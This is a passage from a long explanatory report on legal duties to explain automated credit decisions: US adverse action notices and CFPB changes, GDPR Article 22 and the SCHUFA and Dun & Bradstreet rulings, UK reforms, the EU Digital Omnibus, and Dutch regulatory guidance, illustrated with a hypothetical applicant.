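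The legal duty survives because it never depended on the circulars. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary, and that courts may still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. When the agency listed the 67 documents it was withdrawing, it did not criticise any of them individually on the merits. The ban on citing a failed score is in Regulation B itself, and the requirement to describe the factors actually used is in the commentary. However, the CFPB no longer says outright that complexity is no excuse, and it has withdrawn its guidance on how much detail "purchasing history" needs. Lenders also face less risk of CFPB enforcement, although other federal regulators and the states can still act.

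In 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B. Its summary of the changes, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists none to adverse action notices, but one change affects what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in effect since 21 July, the agency now holds that ECOA does not make lenders liable for disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral.

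In one version of Ana's case, the software marks her down for her neighbourhood. An American lender should say so in its notice if this was a principal reason for the refusal. If the rule also disadvantages one ethnic group much more than others, then on the CFPB's new reading she would have no claim under ECOA on that ground alone, and would need evidence of intentional discrimination. She would still learn of the rule from the notice, but would have lost one of the main ways to challenge it.

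### How well lenders comply

Most evidence on compliance concerns whether companies send the notices at all. The National Consumer Law Center reports that the Federal Reserve, which examines certain state banks, listed failures to comply with the FCRA's notice rules among the most common consumer violations in 2022. Consumer advocates also say that landlords often don't send required notices. Individuals can do little about missing notices, because many courts have read a 2003 amendment as ending their right to sue over FCRA notices.

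Much less is documented about how accurate the reasons are and how well applicants understand them. Accuracy is hard to check from outside because applicants see the letter but not the model. If the lender's software wrongly names an applicant's debts as the main problem, and she does have debts, she has no cause for suspicion and is much less likely to complain than if the reason looked absurd.

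Some of the information that might help outsiders is also disappearing. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. It argued that the cuts to this reporting removed unnecessary burdens that would raise the cost of credit and might make it less available. The agency has also announced that it will stop publishing the narratives in consumer complaints. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on models that replaced several older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models (OCC, 2026).

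ECOA covers credit accounts but not ordinary deposits, so bank account closures give some idea of what happens when no one has to give reasons. According to the National Consumer Law Center, complaints to the CFPB about closed accounts have more than doubled since 2017, and customers often cannot find out why the bank acted. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to over a million people whose accounts it had improperly frozen or closed, relying largely on an automated fraud detection system. A duty to give reasons might not have prevented the errors, but it would have given customers something to dispute while they had no access to their money.

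### Short reasons and their critics

Lenders have a reasonable case for short, standard reasons. A large lender can produce them cheaply for every refusal and check them against a fixed list, and an applicant can read four phrases in a few seconds. A full account of how a model weighed hundreds of inputs would cost more to produce, and most applicants would probably learn less from it. The commentary partly supports this view, since it advises against giving more than four reasons and allows lenders to leave out how each factor affected the decision.

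Critics mainly object to vague reasons. Under the 2023 circular, as reproduced by Compliance Alliance, lenders do not comply if their reasons are "overly broad, vague" or otherwise fail to inform the applicant. A reason can be both short and informative. "Debts too high for your income" is hardly longer than "debts relative to income", and a lender could add the pass mark in one more line. This is harder for models in which factors interact strongly, because an accurate reason might have to describe a combination of factors.

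Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. In November 2026 it criticised the OCC's new framework for supervising AI at banks, saying it ignores the risk that models reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes Evan LeFlore of Better Markets asking how a bank that can't explain a denial can "claim its processes are credible". ECOA already requires the explanation, so the audits would be the larger change. They could test whether the stated reasons match what the model did, which applicants can't do themselves.

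Supporters also argue that the notices do some good even if applicants never act on them. A federal appeals court reasoned in 1983 that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. That is plausible, but the effect should weaken if lenders think nobody will check the explanations.

### Correcting a refusal without a right to review

The two notices are most useful together when the lender has used wrong data. If the court judgment in Ana's file is not hers, the ECOA notice should list it and the FCRA notice should identify the agency that reported it. She can then get her file for free and dispute the entry, which puts her in a better position than Jo was in. But the lender does not have to reopen its decision once the file is corrected, and Ana may have to apply again. The guidance that the CFPB withdrew in 2025 also included an opinion on agencies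 that match records to people by name alone, and a circular on how agencies should investigate disputes.

The notices help Ana least when the software has no field for her recovery or her permanent contract. She can send the lender the contract, but ECOA does not require anyone to read it.

Some American borrowers have that right. Lenders in the Farm Credit System, a national network that lends mainly to farmers, must give specific reasons for a refusal and tell the applicant how to have it reviewed. Under the rule, as reproduced by LegalFix, applicants have 30 days to request a review in writing and may appear in person before a credit review committee. A farmer in Ana's position could bring the contract to that meeting. Most other borrowers get a review only if the lender chooses to give one. Colorado will accept the federal notices in place of its own from January 2027, but it does not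 change what they contain.

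## Europe's Article 22 and the SCHUFA credit score

In the United States, a borrower who is refused credit can usually learn the lender's reasons but cannot make anyone reconsider. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, lets people demand human review of some automated decisions. It does not mention a right to an explanation, and lawyers long disputed whether other parts of the GDPR provide one. Article 22 also covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

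### The ban and its exceptions

The first paragraph of Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, denial of a child or housing benefit is a legal effect, and refusal of credit or a job is similarly significant. Automated processing includes profiling, in which software evaluates personal traits such as reliability or performance at work.

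An organisation may still leave such a decision to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a bank's software refused Ana a loan on either basis, she could ask for a member of staff to look at her case, send in her new employment contract and expect an answer to her objection. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, which Article 22 does not specify. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

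A bank can use the contract exception only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. A bank has to assess Ana before lending to her, but a loan officer could do it. The Working Party read the exception narrowly and held that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. It suggested that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might qualify, because it cannot realistically sift them by hand. On that reading, many ordinary online lenders would need their customers' consent instead, and consent is only valid if people can refuse it without losing out.

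### A human signature

Suppose a bank wants to avoid all these conditions, so it hires an officer to confirm the software's refusals. It gives her 240 files in an eight-hour day, or two minutes for each (the figures are invented). Because a person takes part in every decision, the bank argues that none is solely automated. If the bank is right, Ana loses the protection of both the ban and the three safeguards. Bygrave saw this weakness in the 1995 version of the rule.

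The Working Party's answer was that organisations cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. That excludes the officer with two minutes a file, but Ana has no way of knowing about her. The refusal letter may carry a signature, and the evidence of how long the officer spent on the file stays inside the bank. (Drivers whose accounts Uber closed have since tested in court what counts as real involvement.)

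Two companies can also divide a decision between them. One calculates a credit score and passes it to the other, where an employee makes the final decision to refuse a loan. The scoring company can say that it makes no decisions, and the lender can say that it doesn't decide by software alone. German lending worked like this for years, until the case of a borrower known as OQ reached the EU Court of Justice.

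### OQ and her score

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency and holds data on about 68 million people. It predicts how likely a person is to pay what she owes by assigning her to a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. Banks, landlords, phone companies and online shops buy the resulting scores.

A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. In July 2018 SCHUFA told her her score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores. It would not say which facts it had used or how much weight each carried, because it regarded the method as a trade secret. It added that it only provided information to its business customers, who made the decisions.

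OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined in 2020 to act against SCHUFA. She then sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw that OQ could be left without a remedy even if both companies were telling the truth. SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated but denied making a decision, and the bank that had made the decision could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

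### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. It held that "decision" is a broad concept that can include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost every case if the score is too low. The score therefore significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, even though another company refused her the loan.

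The Court also relied on the purpose of the rule. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, organisations could avoid Article 22 by buying the automated part from another company, leaving a gap in people's legal protection.

Finally, the judges held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the affected person complains. This settled whether the article is a ban or merely a right to object, a choice Belgium and Norway had made differently under the 1995 directive.

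"Draws strongly" came from the question that Wiesbaden had put, and the Court of Justice did not define it or set a percentage. Wiesbaden's own account of lending shows why a single percentage would mislead. A good score did not guarantee a loan, because the bank might still refuse for lack of security, whereas a bad score nearly always meant refusal. Suppose a bank's records look like this (the figures are invented):

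| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 applicants with a good score | 30 | 70 |
| 100 applicants with a bad score | 97 | 3 |

The bank's officers rejected 30 applicants whom the score favoured and approved only 3 whom it did not. The bank could cite these 33 departures, out of 200 cases, as evidence of independent judgment, but applicants with a bad score, who need the protection, had only a 3% chance of an officer overriding the score.

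Even a rate of 97% does not prove that the officers relied on the score. People with bad scores often have unpaid debts, and an officer who never saw the score might refuse most of them anyway. Finding out whether officers relied on it would require looking at how they handle the files, for instance whether they open the other documents before refusing. The Court of Justice did not have to do this, because it took the Wiesbaden court's finding as given.

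### Consequences for scoring firms and banks

After the ruling, an agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores needs one of the three exceptions to calculate them. Consent is hard to obtain from 68 million people. The contract exception is uncertain too, because the agency normally has no contract with the borrower. SCHUFA had relied on section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which allowed scoring under certain conditions. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether this section was valid, but noted that court's serious doubts and held that a national law could not lower the GDPR's general standards.

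Whether the ban applies also depends on how banks use the score, which the agency does not control. The same score is an automated decision if a bank follows it almost blindly, but only information if the bank weighs it against payslips and savings. After the judgment, SCHUFA said its customers had reported that scores were important but usually not the sole deciding factor. It was prudent for banks to say this, and borrowers could not check whether it was true.

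A bank that wants to keep using scores has two main options. It can give its officers the time and authority to depart from them. Article 22 then no longer applies, but applicants get a real human assessment before any refusal. Or the bank can feed the score into its own software with many other facts and let the software decide. The bank itself then makes a solely automated decision and owes applicants the safeguards. Either option would help Ana. She gains least if the score weighs fairly heavily and an officer gives her file a fairly quick look, because each company can then argue that the other took the decisive step.

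The ruling can also assign the review to the wrong company. If SCHUFA's score is the decision, SCHUFA has to provide the human intervention. That works if Ana's file contains another person's court judgment, because SCHUFA can delete the entry and recalculate the score. But if she has recovered from an illness and signed a permanent contract, only the bank can take the contract into account, because SCHUFA does not record income and its reviewer has nowhere to enter it.

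The reasoning extends beyond credit. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities could suspend a family's payments just because a risk model had selected its file. Officials examined the selected files, so the authorities could have argued that Article 22 did not apply. After the SCHUFA ruling, a family in that position could argue that the risk score was itself a decision.

### Later rulings and German law

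Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling within a single organisation. The Austrian employment service wanted to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. A lower court had accepted that advisers made the final choice. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the advisers' formal power to disagree was no longer enough to settle the matter, and the lower court had not established how strongly they would draw on the calculated result.

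In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled on what companies must tell people about such scores. The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's own case that November, seven years after her complaint, and found that SCHUFA had not explained her score adequately. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit records. The company had not given them adequate reasons when they asked.

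The German government tried to replace section 31 soon after the SCHUFA ruling. Its bill of February 2024 would have allowed scoring but banned certain inputs, including names, home addresses, social network data and payments in and out of bank accounts. The ban on addresses would have removed the rule that marks Ana down for her neighbours' defaults. The bill lapsed when Germany's coalition collapsed and an early election followed in February 2025.

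The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any consumer credit check that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not "solely" automated. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Ana would no longer have to prove that the officer's role was a formality. The directive does not cover mortgages, or decisions by landlords, employers and benefits offices.

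### Britain's replacement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

The old list of exceptions now matters only for sensitive data. Under Article 22B, an organisation that uses such data still needs explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest. With other data, it can automate decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. A British lender can therefore refuse Ana automatically on the basis of its legitimate interests, without asking for her consent or showing that automation is necessary. It still has to weigh those interests against hers, and it cannot rely on the new "recognised" legitimate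 interests, such as preventing crime, for which Parliament has dropped this requirement.

Article 22C sets out the safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone. The organisation must give people information about the decision, which need not include reasons, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22C is in one respect wider than Article 22, which lists its safeguards only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

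Article 22A of the British text also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so an officer's review of the file only after a complaint does not count as involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the result. This addresses some of the concern behind the SCHUFA case, since credit scoring is a form of profiling, but the British text does not treat the score itself as the decision.

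In its established guidance on AI, the ICO expects reviewers to play an active part and not routinely apply the software's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to reject it, and should weigh factors beyond the data the software used. In 2026 the ICO consulted on new draft guidance about Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of human involvement are or are not meaningful. For example, they could decide whether a signature from the officer with two minutes per file counts as meaningful involvement.

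Supporters of the change argue that the old rule was unclear and discouraged harmless automation, even where customers could easily ask for a review. The drawback is that more people have to request a review after being refused. For Ana, the difference may be small if the lender tells her plainly what to do and answers within days.

### The Commission's new wording

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under its version of Article 22, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only under one of the three existing grounds. The Commission added that the contract ground applies "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

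The first change is less dramatic than it looks, because a right with three exceptions and a rule that permits something only under three conditions both forbid it in all other cases. The new form could even have made it clearer that the ban applies without people having to invoke it. But it would have removed the wording on which the Court of Justice based its SCHUFA ruling, and replaced the person's right with a permission for the organisation.

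The addition to the contract ground matters more in practice. A bank could no longer lose that ground merely because it also employs loan officers. It would still owe Ana human intervention afterwards, because the Commission did not intend to change the safeguards. However, the Commission's drafting left a problem unresolved, because the safeguards apply to the cases listed in the second paragraph of Article 22, and the Commission moved that list into the first.

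The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to any change to the GDPR. In February, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) set out the Commission's wording for Article 22 without adding to it. By 21 May, a revised compromise from the Cypriot presidency, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, corrected the reference to the safeguards and moved the Commission's point about contracts out of the article.

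That point remained in recital 38, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law. Under the recital, the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller" (the organisation responsible for the data) from leaving it to software. If several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, so a court could still read "necessary" strictly.

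| | EU law in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Permission on three grounds only | Right not to be subject to them | Permission with safeguards, except for sensitive data |
| Can a bank rely on the contract ground if staff could decide? | Disputed, and regulators read it narrowly | Yes, under the article itself | Yes, according to a recital | It does not need this ground for ordinary data |
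| Human intervention afterwards | Yes, for contract and consent | Meant to stay the same | Yes, for contract and consent | Yes, for all such decisions |

### Arguments over the change

The Commission justifies its proposal on grounds of legal certainty. A human could in theory take almost any decision that software takes, so on a strict reading the contract exception would cover almost nothing. Companies would then depend on consent, which many customers give without reading, and nobody would be better protected. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the contract clause the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22 and regrets its move to a recital. Barczentewicz argues for lighter data rules generally, and complains that governments are leaving the hard questions to the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national privacy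 regulators coordinate their work.

The GDPR already gives the Board the task of specifying the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22, so the May text's amendment may do little more than update the paragraph numbers. This weakens one of the paper's examples, Barczentewicz's objection that the May text would have the Board specify those criteria.

Supporters of the present rule can answer that the strict reading gives a bank a reason to keep people involved before a refusal goes out, because otherwise it has to show why software must decide alone. If cost and speed were sufficient grounds, nearly every online business could use the contract exception, and the ban would apply mainly to organisations whose decisions don't involve a contract. This argument depends on how good the earlier human check was. Ana gains nothing from a rule that preserves the officer with two minutes per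 file, and might do better with an openly automated refusal followed by a proper review.

Some governments wanted to cut the rules further. In comments reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Germany asked for ways to exempt small and medium-sized firms and low-risk processing from the GDPR entirely, as far as the EU treaties and international law permit. An exempt firm would also be free from Article 22, although a business that uses software to refuse people loans or jobs could hardly claim that its processing was low-risk.

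### Access to the evidence

The package would also limit the right of access to personal data, a change that could affect automated decisions as much as the new Article 22. People often discover how software treated them by asking for a copy of their data, as OQ did. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for a request if the person "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A worker who wants her records to challenge a dismissal has such a purpose, as does a borrower preparing a lawsuit.

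The May text replaced this test with a narrower one, which requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include provoking a refusal to claim compensation, offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and using the right with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure. A company's lawyers might well quote the last example against someone gathering evidence for a trial. In November 2026 Muna Turki reported in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a series on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that a European Trade Union Institute study had found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

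The package would also exempt some small businesses, such as a craftsman with a list of clients, from telling customers how they use their data. The Commission and the Council both excluded any business that makes automated decisions under Article 22 from this exemption.

### The position in December 2026

The governments reached a common position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The final position may differ on Article 22 from the May text, which was a draft. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and that talks between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has its own position.

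Parliament is still some way from an agreement of its own. Two weeks before the Council reached its agreement, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's political camps as far apart. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the privacy parts of the package. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its original wording, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

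## The Dun & Bradstreet ruling on what an explanation must contain

Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of that argument in February 2025, in the case of a woman in Austria whose mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month.

### The dispute over the text

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not binding, and Article 22 does not list explanation among its safeguards. Articles 13 to 15 are binding and require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Organisations must volunteer this information under Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain someone's data, and must provide it under Article 15 when that person asks for it.

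Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed". An earlier draft had included a right to have individual decisions explained, and they thought lawmakers had dropped it on purpose. A notice under Article 13 also normally goes out before any decision is made, so it can only describe the system in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, Wachter and her colleagues gave it the same meaning. On this reading, a bank would owe Ana a general explanation of its lending software but not the reason it refused her.

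Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no single provision is called a right to explanation, but denied that the right was "illusory". They argued that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it, and should at least help her use her other rights. Ana can also make a request under Article 15 after the refusal, when the bank has a result to explain. SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018), an article from a British society for technology lawyers, agreed with them.

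### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Austrian customer appears in the court papers as CK. Her operator refused to sign or extend the contract because an automated check by the credit agency Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose anything more.

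The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, the agency then had two weeks to explain the logic or justify withholding it. It disclosed nothing further. CK asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, to act. The city refused in January 2020 because it thought the agency had told her enough.

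The Vienna court held that the city had no business reconsidering a final judgment. But Austrian law required an enforcement order to state exactly what the agency had to do, and the judges needed a university professor to work that out. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor;
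- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The judges also suspected that the agency's account was untrue. It gave CK a very good credit rating, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. So that CK could check the account, the expert wanted the agency to add a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could reveal other people's data as well as the agency's method. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how detailed an explanation must be, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens when it contains secrets.

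### The Court's standard

The CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025, more than five years after the order that CK was trying to enforce. The Court held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and what result it produced. It relied more on the article's purpose than on its wording. People need the information to state their view and contest the decision, and those rights would not fully protect someone who could not first understand the reasons. The Court also cited Recital 71 in support. Its ruling linked explanation to contesting a decision, a link that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had found missing from the GDPR's text.

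The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Because the explanation must cover what was actually applied, the agency in CK's case must explain any difference between the score the operator received and the one the agency had shown her.

An explanation can't consist only of a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation also can't avoid explaining a decision by claiming that its system is too complex. The American CFPB took a similar position in the circulars it withdrew in May 2025, but the Court's interpretation binds judges throughout the EU.

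The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In an invented example, an agency rates Ana on three facts from 1 (best) to 5 and averages the ratings, and a phone company refuses anyone whose average is above 3.5. Ana's ratings are 3, 5 and 4, so her average is 4.0 and the company refuses her.

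| Fact | Ana's value | A different fact | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28 | 3 | Aged 35 (value 2) | 3.67 | Refused |
| Lives in the north district | 5 | Lives in the west district (value 3) | 3.33 | Accepted |
| One year at her address | 4 | Three years there (value 2) | 3.33 | Accepted |

Telling Ana that the score uses "equal weighting" would be accurate but would tell her almost nothing, since that applies to every customer. The formula alone would not help much, because it doesn't show that the agency gives her district the worst possible value. The third column does show her what lost her the contract, but it is less useful as advice. If Ana moved to the west district, her time at the address would start again, and if the agency gave a newcomer 5 for that, her score would be 3.67 and the company would still refuse her. The table also doesn't show why the agency rates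 the north district so badly, which she would want to know if she suspected discrimination.

The Court was less generous about verification. CK can demand the data the agency holds about her, including the credit profile it produced, and check that it is correct. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it gave her no direct right to see other people's scores. *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, notes that the Court left open what counts as "meaningful", and looks to computer science and American standards agencies for more concrete criteria.

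### Who examines the trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring method can easily qualify, because if it were disclosed, competitors could copy it and some applicants might learn to manipulate it.

Austrian law had generally ruled out access to personal data where it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the data protection authority or a court must weigh the interests in each case. An organisation that wants to withhold information to protect a business secret or other people's data must therefore give the disputed material to the authority or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. In Ana's case, the authority could look at the agency's ratings for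 every district and order the agency to reveal only the rating for her district.

This stops a company from deciding for itself what to keep secret, and lets someone check whether the explanation is true without publishing the method. The GDPR entitles the authorities to all the information they need and binds their staff to secrecy, but the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the procedure places an additional burden on them. Officials have to understand a scoring model well enough to tell which parts Ana needs and which a competitor could exploit. The Vienna court had to appoint a professor to find out what an adequate answer would contain.

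Data protection authorities are also short of time. Austria's Datenschutzbehörde (2025) said that from July 2025 it could not replace most of its roughly 20 administrative trainees, although it was about to take on new duties, including some concerning AI. The Datenschutzbehörde (2026) newsletter reported that complaints had risen noticeably in 2025 while staff numbers had fallen. Monterie (2026), in *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, reported that the Dutch authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. Its 2027 budget is nevertheless €3.1 million lower, at €56.8 million, according to Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. These figures cover all kinds of privacy work, so they do not measure how well either authority can examine an algorithm, but a dispute over a €10 contract is unlikely to get priority.

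### Austrian rulings since 2025

Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the explanations that credit scoring now required. Later that year, it ruled on a complaint that the privacy group noyb had brought for a consumer against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) gave KSV1870 four weeks to provide an explanation.

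The Federal Administrative Court applied the new standard in May 2025 to a complaint from 2018. *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that the credit agency first denied making automated decisions. It then claimed trade secrecy, but despite the judges' repeated requests, it neither specified what was secret nor handed the material over. It emerged only during the proceedings that the agency had passed on a score of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness". The judges rejected the secrecy claim and ordered a proper explanation within four weeks. The agency was probably the one in CK's case, because both merged with another company on the same day in September 2021.

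So the procedure can overcome an unsupported claim of secrecy, though here it took more than six years. The case is weaker evidence of how well the procedure works when a company does submit its model and the judges have the harder task of deciding what to reveal.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since narrowed the group of people who can ask for an explanation. Its June 2026 ruling concerned a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A bad score could lead the company's software to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and the lower court upheld the order because it considered the possibility of a refusal sufficient. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), which had already rejected the same reasoning in December 2025, set that judgment aside.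 It found that the lower court had not established that a decision had actually been made about the man, or how it had affected him.

That is a defensible reading, since Article 15 ties the explanation to automated decisions, and otherwise an agency might owe one to everybody in its database. But it creates a problem of proof. Ana knows that a shop refused her and the agency knows how it calculated her score, but only the shop knows whether the score was decisive. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth made this easier for consumers by presuming that a business that pays for scores largely bases its decisions on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Other German judges have left the burden of proof with the affected person, reasoning that the agency doesn't know how its customers make their decisions either.

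### The Dutch draft guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has drafted guidelines on how to apply the Court's standard. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) gives 21 April 2026 as the date of the draft and 26 May as the deadline for comments. According to CPDP's workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP would publish its guidance later in the year.

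PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation in the regulator's draft. A general explanation must always be available, for example in the privacy statement shown when people enter their data. The organisation must also give a specific explanation when someone requests access to their data or invokes their rights under Article 22. This explanation must cover the personal data used as factors, the essential parts of the algorithm (such as the weights and intermediate steps), and the connection between the data and the result. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can take two more in complex cases.

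This list is in some tension with the CJEU's warning against describing every step. An organisation has to select what matters and put it in ordinary words. The AP gives the example of a letter that attributes a high score to "FEAT_1_V.0.1", and prefers one that names the requested loan amount as the most important factor. That sentence alone gives little more information than an American adverse action notice, so the organisation would still have to add the data and the weights. The AP also draws on a 2024 ruling by the Amsterdam district court to advise against words such as "may" and "possibly", which leave the reader unsure whether a factor counted.

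How much an organisation can explain depends on its model. The AP gives the example of an easily explained model that predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. For more complicated models, engineers can estimate how much each factor contributed. One common method, SHAP, averages a factor's effect over the orders in which the factors could be added, as in the American example where Ana's debts and her new job each received 32.5 points. Engineers can also show which changes to the data would have changed the result. The AP cites a study which found that no technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so organisations may have to add further information.

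The AP sees no technique sufficient for the most opaque models. It wants organisations to establish whether they can explain such a model's decisions before they use it. If the final guidance keeps this point and the AP enforces it, some models will be unusable for solely automated decisions with serious effects. The AP also rules out asking a language model to explain its own answers. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 can add that 3 times 3 is 9, but this justifies the answer without describing how the model arrived at it.

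Under the draft, a company may shorten the explanation, but not omit it, if it has a real trade secret or can show a risk that people will manipulate the system. A general worry about business interests is not enough. The company must tell the person that it has held something back and why, and that she can complain to the AP or go to court.

### Can an explanation keep people quiet?

*A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Edwards, 2020) lists among the main works of the debate a 2017 article by Edwards and Michael Veale, which calls a right to an explanation "not the remedy you are looking for". One danger is that an explanation takes the place of a remedy. A polite letter naming three factors makes a refusal look considered, and Ana may accept it even if the rule is unfair or the letter is wrong, while the company has fulfilled its duty without changing anything.

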